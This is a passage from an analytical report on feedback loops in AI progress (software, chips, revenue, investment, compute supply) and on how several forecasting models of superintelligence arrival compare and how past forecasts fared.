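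The combined figures are fairly cautious. If the strengths of the software and chip technology loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one could sustain acceleration. The combined figure of 75% is lower, even though it also includes cases where neither loop is strong enough alone but the two together are. This implies that the loops tend to be strong or weak together.

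An AI-technology explosion would probably be less sudden than a software explosion, even though adding a loop can only speed progress up. It would happen without a software explosion only if the software loop were too weak to cause one, and progress would then have to wait for new chips.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three scenarios fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** Software and chip technology are not enough. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
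- **Bumpy:** Software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows. Chip research and production restart the acceleration later.
- **Rapid:** Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip research and production so much that progress hardly slows in between.

Different countries would matter in each type of explosion. Most AI compute is in the United States, where a software explosion would be most likely. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

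### How two weak loops can sustain each other

Two loops that would each fade on its own can keep each other going. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for this. It extends the kind of growth model Jones introduced to cover several fields of research, where progress in one field makes research in the others more productive.

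The condition uses a feedback matrix. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, each entry is the percentage by which one input improves faster when the level of an input, either the same one or another, is 1% higher. Here is a purely illustrative matrix for software and chips:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software improvement | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Speed of chip improvement | +0.5% | +0.6% |

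Speed here means improvement per year, or dA/dt in Jones's equation. For software to keep growing by the same percentage every year, its speed has to rise by 1% whenever its level rises by 1%. With the chips fixed, speed rises by only 0.6%, so the percentage growth rate falls and is 24% lower by the time software has doubled. The growth rate of chips would fall in the same way if software stayed fixed.

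If both improve by 1%, each speeds up by 0.6% from its own progress and 0.5% from the other's. The total, 1.1%, is more than the 1% needed to keep the growth rate steady. Once both have doubled, each is growing about 7% faster than before.

The 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a mix of changes whose proportions it leaves the same. The matrix multiplies equal gains in software and chips by 1.1, and it multiplies a gain in one and an equal loss in the other by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An imbalance between the two therefore fades, leaving equal gains, so growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

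When the two own effects are equal, the formula is short:

largest eigenvalue = own effect + √(product of the two cross effects)

The next table keeps both own effects at 0.6 and changes the cross effects:

| Effect of chips on software | Effect of software on chips | Largest eigenvalue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Accelerates |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.0 | Stays steady |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 | Slows |
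| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Slows |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.05 | Accelerates |

Because the cross effects multiply, a strong effect in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but not for a missing one. If AI were useless for chip research, better chips would still speed up software progress, but software progress wouldn't lead to better chips. The same would be true if AI produced excellent chip designs but no fab had the capacity to make them.

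A shortage of experimental compute could stop a software explosion without stopping an AI-technology explosion. If software research needs a lot of compute, better software speeds up that research less, but better chips speed it up more. Suppose software's effect on itself fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and the effect of chips on software rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The matrix's largest eigenvalue would still be 1.1, so growth would still accelerate, though progress would depend much more on the slower chip loop. The eigenvalue doesn't include delays, so it can't show how soon growth would accelerate.

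### What partial automation adds

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI automates all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

Even a 5% weight on AI labour can matter. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with that weight, a millionfold increase in AI labour doubles output (1,000,000^0.05 ≈ 2). That gain is small for such a large increase, but it gives software some effect on the other sectors, and a software loop that is already strong needs only a small boost from them.

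The result is very different if the remaining tasks are bottlenecks. With the strong complements used earlier (σ = 0.5), unlimited AI labour at a weight of 5% would raise output by only about 5%. The most that output can multiply is 1 ÷ (1 − AI's weight), which is 2-fold at a weight of 50%, 10-fold at 90% and 100-fold at 99%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, in effect, to keep raising this limit before growth reaches it. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much they would hold back the rest.

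The six-year figure is mainly useful as evidence that modest help from sources other than software can matter a great deal. It is a weak guide to dates, because Ord's argument about minimum generation times applies even more to fabs than to training runs. Six years is barely enough to build one round of new leading-edge fabs, unless AI makes construction much faster, so most of the early acceleration would have to come from software and from better chips made in existing fabs.

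### Revenue as a feedback loop

More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more compute. This can happen across the whole economy, if AI raises GDP and people invest part of the gain in compute, or within one company, whose better model brings in more customers. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for both. If the software loop and the loop through revenue and training compute are each too weak alone, progress still accelerates when three effects add up to more than 1:

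software loop + revenue spent on training + revenue spent on research compute > 1

Each term is the further gain in capability that eventually follows from an initial gain of 1%. Take some illustrative numbers for a company whose software loop returns 0.6%. Suppose the initial gain also raises its revenue by 0.5%, and it buys 0.5% more compute of every kind. If capability rises half as fast as training compute in percentage terms, the extra training adds 0.25%. The extra research compute eventually makes algorithms 0.4% more efficient, which adds another 0.2%:

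0.6 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.05

Progress accelerates. If revenue rose by only 0.25%, the last two terms would halve and the total would fall to about 0.83. How much revenue responds to capability can therefore decide whether progress accelerates, even for a company whose software loop is fairly strong.

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration may be an effect of averaging rather than a sign that the loop is gaining strength. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the overall growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

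Todd asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing as fast once it had caught up with OpenAI's. Growth sped up at first, with annualised revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Tripling every quarter would mean roughly 80-fold growth a year, a pace that neither Todd nor Epoch AI expects to last. Todd's main reason is that there isn't enough compute, so the supply of chips limits this loop too.

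### Revenue and investors' expectations

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations. Investment creates a different loop from revenue, which arrives after customers have found a model useful. Investors can pay for compute years earlier, which shortens the delay, but they can stop paying if their expectations fall while the models are still improving.

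According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending was on course to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Its revenue in May was running at about $11 billion a quarter, which would cover that spending, though not necessarily all its other costs. But it had also signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity to be delivered over a number of years, based on expected demand rather than existing sales. OpenAI's plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 exceeds even its annualised revenue, which You and Bye put at a little over $40 billion, and OpenAI has other costs too.

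Much of the money for chips comes from a third source, the profits of older businesses. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The large cloud companies leading the expansion earned their operating profit largely from products such as advertising and ordinary cloud services, so they can keep building for a while even if AI earns little. But capital spending already takes most of that profit.

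Only the part of this spending that happens because AI has become more capable counts as feedback. If investors would have tripled their spending whatever the models could do, the extra chips would still speed up progress, but as an outside input rather than as part of the loop. Revenue figures alone can't separate the two kinds of spending. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how companies' financing costs respond to new capabilities, which would help to distinguish them.

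Investors also tend to expand in steps. They might pay for ten times as much compute and see what it earns before deciding on the next tenfold increase, because a failed thousandfold increase would be ruinous. Epoch AI argues that this adds a delay, because larger projects take longer to build and investors must wait longer for evidence about returns.

### Limits on chips and power

More money buys more compute only if someone can supply it. An AI chip needs advanced logic to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main limit, probably until the end of 2027. Spending on components by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon rose from $22 billion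 in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

Advanced logic has become harder to get. Epoch AI found that the same four companies used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the large cloud companies would now spend even more if there were enough capacity to make advanced logic and memory, and identifies TSMC's 3-nanometre process as one of the tightest limits.

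Shortages weaken the revenue loop because part of any extra money goes into higher prices. The price of renting AI chips had been falling about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose 30% in four months in early 2026. A company whose budget also grew 30% over those months could rent no more compute than before. High prices also encourage suppliers to expand, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and chip-printing machines at SK Hynix, a memory maker. AI money is therefore beginning to fund chip production directly, though a major fab upgrade takes about two years.

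Epoch AI estimates how the delays lengthen as a company invests more in compute:

| Investment in compute | Main source of delay | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
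| About $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new fab | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that this would delay OpenAI's first trillion dollars' worth of compute from about 2030 to about 2035. The slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's spending so far. The projection started from growth of 2.2-fold a year, but the company's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026.

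One reason may be that AI companies can still rent data centres that others have already built. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Lead times also vary a lot. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years.

Power is a similar problem. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects at least 10 gigawatts in 2027. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion in cancelled projects over three years. That is less than a tenth of what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres in one year, so opposition has slowed the expansion only a little, though it could matter more as the sites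 get bigger.

### When companies run out of other people's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. They can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% in about five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total supply.

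Quadrupling the total supply of computing power every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's output. If it only doubled each year, it would reach about 8% of today's output after three years and 64% after six. The economy would have to grow enormously to support that, so AI would have to raise GDP enough to fund further spending, not just raise AI companies' revenue.

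There is little sign of that second loop yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years. A 0.8% gain across the world economy would be slightly less than AI companies and their suppliers already invest in a year.

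## What forecasting models assume about parallel progress

Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive requires assumptions about how these loops interact. Most forecasting models multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency, convert the result into a level of capability, and assume that AI speeds up research once it is capable enough. They differ in which feedbacks they include and how early automation begins to matter. Those choices can move a forecast by decades, even when forecasters agree on how fast AI is improving now.

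### Extrapolating effective compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold. He then added gains from "unhobbling", which means changes such as tools and longer reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. By his comparison, four years of this growth took models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4). He argued that another jump of that size would make human-level AI plausible by 2027.

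In Aschenbrenner's forecast, each trend continues independently until AI can do the work of an AI researcher. He thought automation might then compress ten years of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The forecast counts a new learning method either as part of the algorithmic trend or as unhobbling.

### Simulating investment and automation

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, brings automation in much earlier. It builds on *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. In Davidson's model, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

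software efficiency × computing power per dollar × spending

Research raises the first two, while economic growth and investors' enthusiasm raise the third. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in research and in the wider economy, which speeds up all three.

Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and training it to do all of them would take 10^36. He calculated that without help from AI, developers could cover a factor of 10 of that ten-thousandfold gap by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, and the remaining factor of 1,000 would take about eight years. A more careful simulation gave 12 years without automation and five with it. When he varied all the parameters, the median time was about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5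 years.

Even partial automation helps in this model. If AI does a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). With unlimited AI labour and Davidson's guess about bottlenecks, the factor is at most the cube of that:

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
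| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

In Davidson's model, investors increase spending faster once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, and a shortage of compute for experiments can slow software research. The model therefore links scaling and automated research in both directions, but it assumes that 2020 methods would be enough for human-level AI, given enough compute. It can represent a paradigm shift only as a reduction in the compute required. The model's median date for human-level AI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's, and Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after that milestone.

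Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the loop to the whole economy. Investment in chips, factories and research produces effective compute, which determines which tasks AI can do. Automation raises economic output, part of which is reinvested. Davidson chose in advance how quickly spending would grow after the wake-up. GATE instead calculates how much a planner would invest to maximise the long-run value of consumption, so AI spending rises when the returns justify it. In the model, expanding computing capacity quickly costs extra, and energy can run short.

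GATE doesn't give a single headline date because users set its parameters. It treats algorithmic progress as one-dimensional, so it can't represent a method that helps more at one scale than at another, and it leaves out the supply of data. Epoch AI acknowledges both simplifications. An optional setting makes investors unsure how much compute automation will require and lets them learn from results, but the model still treats a new paradigm only as a gain in efficiency.

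### Extrapolating time horizons

Time-horizon forecasts can leave out the inputs to AI progress. A forecaster extends METR's trend until it reaches a horizon that seems long enough for some purpose. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that if horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, models would reach horizons of about six months in early 2028. That would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies, and human-level AI would follow in 2028 or 2029. In this kind of forecast, a new method such as reinforcement learning appears only as a change in the trend's slope.

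Such a trend lasts only as long as whatever drives it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, therefore tie it to compute. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation with experimental compute in place of labour. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at *r* times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

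growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Growth here means the logarithmic growth rate, and γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, not the weight γ in the production function. With their estimate of 0.454 for γ and a value of about 0.95 for *r*, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the horizon doubles every 23 months.

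Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models trained with too much or too little data for their size. The test covers only two families, and most of the horizons came from benchmarks other than METR's tasks.

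They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Automated research does not speed anything up in this model, because only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast holds only until the start of any software explosion. In a version that includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main version.

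### The AI Futures Model

The group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, has built a much more detailed model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its later updates forecast several milestones, including:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
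- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the model, effective compute determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. These combine with human labour and experimental compute to improve algorithms, which raises effective compute again. The chip supply is an outside input, because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. A new learning method counts as another software improvement.

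The first version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises how much this estimate depends on whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder than the last. Changing that one parameter could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33. METR explains that the largest delays in this model come from steeper diminishing returns to software research and from automation that advances more slowly with effective compute.

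Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to locate the Automated Coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They illustrate the second method with a three-parameter version, in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

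5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed a good deal within a year. In December 2025 its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the three authors' medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland, the most cautious, had an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070.

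In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's assessment of Anthropic as indicating a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

The new dates came partly from running the existing model many times with different parameters and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the dates later, because it implied a more gradual build-up. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

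I would trust the filtered result less than the simpler extrapolations, if the aim is a date.

Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive parameters, the August version had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance, so the surviving runs are outliers. If the model leaves out whatever caused the real acceleration, those runs match the present for the wrong reason and may be wrong about what comes next.

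### Cotra's compounding extrapolation

Cotra's November 2026 forecast uses far fewer parameters. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and treats capability as training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers" (algorithmic innovations). More capable AI speeds up researchers further, so they find multipliers faster. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

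A simple example, with numbers that are not Cotra's, shows how the result depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after every further year's worth of progress at the old rate. The next three steps take six months, three months and six weeks, and the whole series takes one year. If each doubling instead needs three years' worth of progress, the series takes three years. In both cases, the steps stop shrinking once they reach the minimum generation time.

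Automation already matters in this forecast, and a paradigm shift would simply be a large multiplier. The table compares all seven approaches.

| Model | What goes in | How the inputs combine | When automation matters | Paradigm shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Trends in compute, algorithms and unhobbling | Yearly gains multiply | Once AI can replace researchers | Part of the trends |
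| Davidson (2023) | Research spending, chip spending, compute needed for automation | Software × compute per dollar × spending, with feedback | Gradually, with faster spending after 6% of tasks | Only as lower compute requirements |
| GATE (2025) | Economic and technical parameters | Investment, compute, automation and output form a loop | From the first automated tasks | A gain in efficiency |
| *METR Time Horizons* (2026) | Past horizons | One exponential trend | At horizons of about six months | A bend in the trend |
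| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Past horizons and projected compute | Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth | Never | Part of steady algorithmic progress |
| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | Compute, staff, coding uplift, research taste | AI improves algorithms, which improve AI | Gradually, starting with coding | An improvement in software |
| Cotra (2026) | METR's estimate of the current pace | Training compute × multipliers, with compounding | Already | A large multiplier |

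### If compute growth slows

Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency. This definition doesn't imply that the two grow independently, but forecasters assume they do when they change the growth rate of one and leave the other's unchanged. That assumption is risky because developers use compute to find and test algorithms, and some algorithms help only at large scale.

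Suppose compute growth falls from 3.75-fold to 1.5-fold a year because spending stops rising and only hardware improves. If algorithmic efficiency still triples each year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls in proportion to that of compute, to 31% of its old value (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.75). Algorithmic efficiency then grows 3^0.31, or about 1.4-fold, a year, and effective compute grows only about 2.1-fold.

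In an intermediate case, research effort depends equally on compute and staff, and staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year before the slowdown, they would improve about 1.7-fold a year after it.

| Effect on algorithmic progress | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute | Growth over five years |
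|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute | 3 | 11.25 | 180,000-fold |
| None | 3 | 4.5 | 1,800-fold |
| Partial, because staff keeps growing | 1.7 | 2.6 | 110-fold |
| In proportion to compute | 1.4 | 2.1 | 41-fold |

The last two rows use long-run rates, which overstate the early slowdown. Companies would keep the chips they had, so algorithmic progress would slow only as the remaining improvements got harder to find. In the proportional case, with λ between 0.6 and 1, the growth rate would take about 8 to 13 months to fall halfway to its new level. Effective compute would grow 110- to 150-fold over five years instead of 41-fold, still less than a tenth of the figure that assumes independence.

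Automated research could make up the difference. In the intermediate case, effective research labour would have to grow 4-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold for algorithms to keep tripling in efficiency. AI would therefore have to make researchers another 2.5 times as productive every year. The tenfold gain Cotra estimates for Anthropic would cover about two and a half years of this. If labour and compute are strong complements, even faster growth in labour wouldn't be enough for long.

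### Whether past trends include paradigm shifts

The historical trend in algorithmic efficiency already includes breakthroughs, which is a common argument for extrapolating it instead of predicting each one. But very few of those breakthroughs were large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which improved efficiency 352-fold. Without that change, efficiency would have grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year instead of 2.1.

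A forecaster who extends the factor of 2.1 is therefore assuming something like another Transformer every eleven years. Over five years, the trend predicts a 41-fold gain. That is a reasonable average, but the gain would be about 3-fold if no such change arrived and nearly 1,000-fold if one arrived and delivered its full benefit. If these changes came at random, once every eleven years on average, there would be a 63% chance of none in five years.

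Reinforcement learning for reasoning caused a smaller version of this problem. Time horizons began to double twice as fast in 2024, although compute didn't grow much faster. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce the same speedup. Forecasters then had to guess whether the new pace would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that his early-2025 forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new trends, and that AI stayed on the new one.

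Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a paradigm shift to make *Biological Anchors* obsolete. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that no shift that large has happened, and that the 2024 change was too small to count. But Yudkowsky also argued that if the current paradigm would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. That argument still holds, so a slow forecast for one paradigm is a weak reason to expect slow progress overall.

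### Whether one number captures capability

Most of these models use a single index of capability, effective compute, and assume that an AI system with enough of it will be good at everything that matters. Recent evidence fits this poorly, because progress has been behind the AI 2027 scenario on some measures and ahead of it on another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, they and their colleagues estimated that AI's effect on research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

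Measurements of real work differ even more. Naam calculates that the horizons implied by *AI 2027* at 80% success are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for internal work. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks gave almost 27 hours for the best model. These comparisons combine different tasks and methods, but a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

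The assumption matters most for the last step to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Model, the same progress that makes AI superhuman at AI research continues until it is superhuman at all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people with long timelines dispute this step, because AI may need data from fields where data are slow to collect. METR's assessment concerns the automation of AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about what happens afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the link between automated AI research and superintelligence but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

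### Whether elasticities stay constant

Whitfill and colleagues tested what happens if γ falls as compute grows, for which their data provide weak evidence. In that case, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. This small bend in the curve therefore adds more to the delay than the compute slowdown they set out to study.

Another elasticity, the effect of AI capability on research speed, seems to be moving in the opposite direction. Lifland and colleagues argue that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have raised research speed by a larger factor than the point before. If that factor keeps rising linearly, they forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. A model that held the factor at its average since 2024 would give a later date.

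Each increase in compute may add less capability than before, while each increase in capability adds more research, and these changes can offset each other. A constant fitted to the past few years hides both changes and is most likely to fail during the transition that the models are supposed to forecast.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts made before 2026 predicted slower progress than occurred, though not on every measure. The table lists some forecasts that people can already check.

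| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) and Davidson (2023) | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold |
| Survey of over 1,000 AI researchers (December 2024) | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd (2025) | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on a panel Todd joined in 2025 | An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
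| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Overall pace of the scenario | About 75% of that pace by July 2026 |

The error in the first row came mostly from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, but it grew about 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this gap accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute. Their estimates for spending and chip prices were much closer. Over five years, the combined error would make a forecast of effective compute about 230 times too low.

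Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. That is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, which she lowered because she expected slower progress on broader abilities. Astral Codex Ten points out that later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

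This correction makes the model fit the past, but if part of the threefold gain came from growing compute, the corrected model will overestimate the pace of progress whenever compute growth slows. Cotra's low figure, even if it was wrong for the 2020s, may be closer to the truth for a decade of flat spending.

The AI Futures Project's largest recent error came from a different assumption, about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate it. The project's December 2025 model gave later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups. Eleven months later, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was far above what the model allowed. *METR Time Horizons* made a similar mistake when it linked a doubling of research speed to six-month horizons in 2028. Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, when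 measured horizons were still far shorter.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough that broke existing trends. The AI Futures Project now expects current trends to lead to its version of that milestone in 2027. By the end of 2027, one of these views should be much less plausible than it is today.

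Forecasters did better on broad economic effects. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd also found that leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic about capabilities. Advances they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Future dates may also depend less on capability trends than past ones did. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of the essay's political and cultural predictions failed, but its technical predictions mostly held up, including models that write notes to themselves while reasoning and a training run of about 5 × 10^25 operations in 2024. Governments could now change the pace of AI by restricting chips or research, and none of the seven forecasting models predicts whether they will.

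## Whether one route must dominate

People who argue about the future of AI often single out one route as the one that matters, but they mean different things by this. They may mean that the route contributed most to past growth, that it is necessary, so AI would never reach superintelligence without it, or that it is sufficient, so AI would get there even if every other route stopped. These claims are independent. For example, gradient descent, the basic procedure for training neural networks, has changed little in decades, so it accounts for almost none of the recent growth in capability, but no current model would exist without it.

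### Dividing up past growth

A route's contribution to past growth is the easiest of these to calculate. Because the three growth factors that Genewein and colleagues use for effective compute multiply together, a fair way to divide the credit is to count how many times each one doubles effective compute in a year:

| Factor | Yearly growth | Doublings a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 17% |
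| Investment | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 38% |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 1.6 | 45% |
| All three | 11.25-fold | 3.5 | 100% |

Algorithms have the largest single share, but hardware and investment, which together make up physical compute, have a combined 55%. The ranking depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The algorithms' share is 58% if they improve 6-fold a year, but 36% if they improve 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

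A factor's share in the table equals the slowdown from removing it only if the other factors continue unchanged. On that assumption, AI progress would slow by 38% if investment stopped growing. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI progress would eventually slow by 69%. Investment also depends on algorithms, since investors would have bought fewer chips if better algorithms had not made the models useful. When the factors depend on each other, removing one can slow progress by more than its share, and the slowdowns from removing each one separately can add up to more than 100%.

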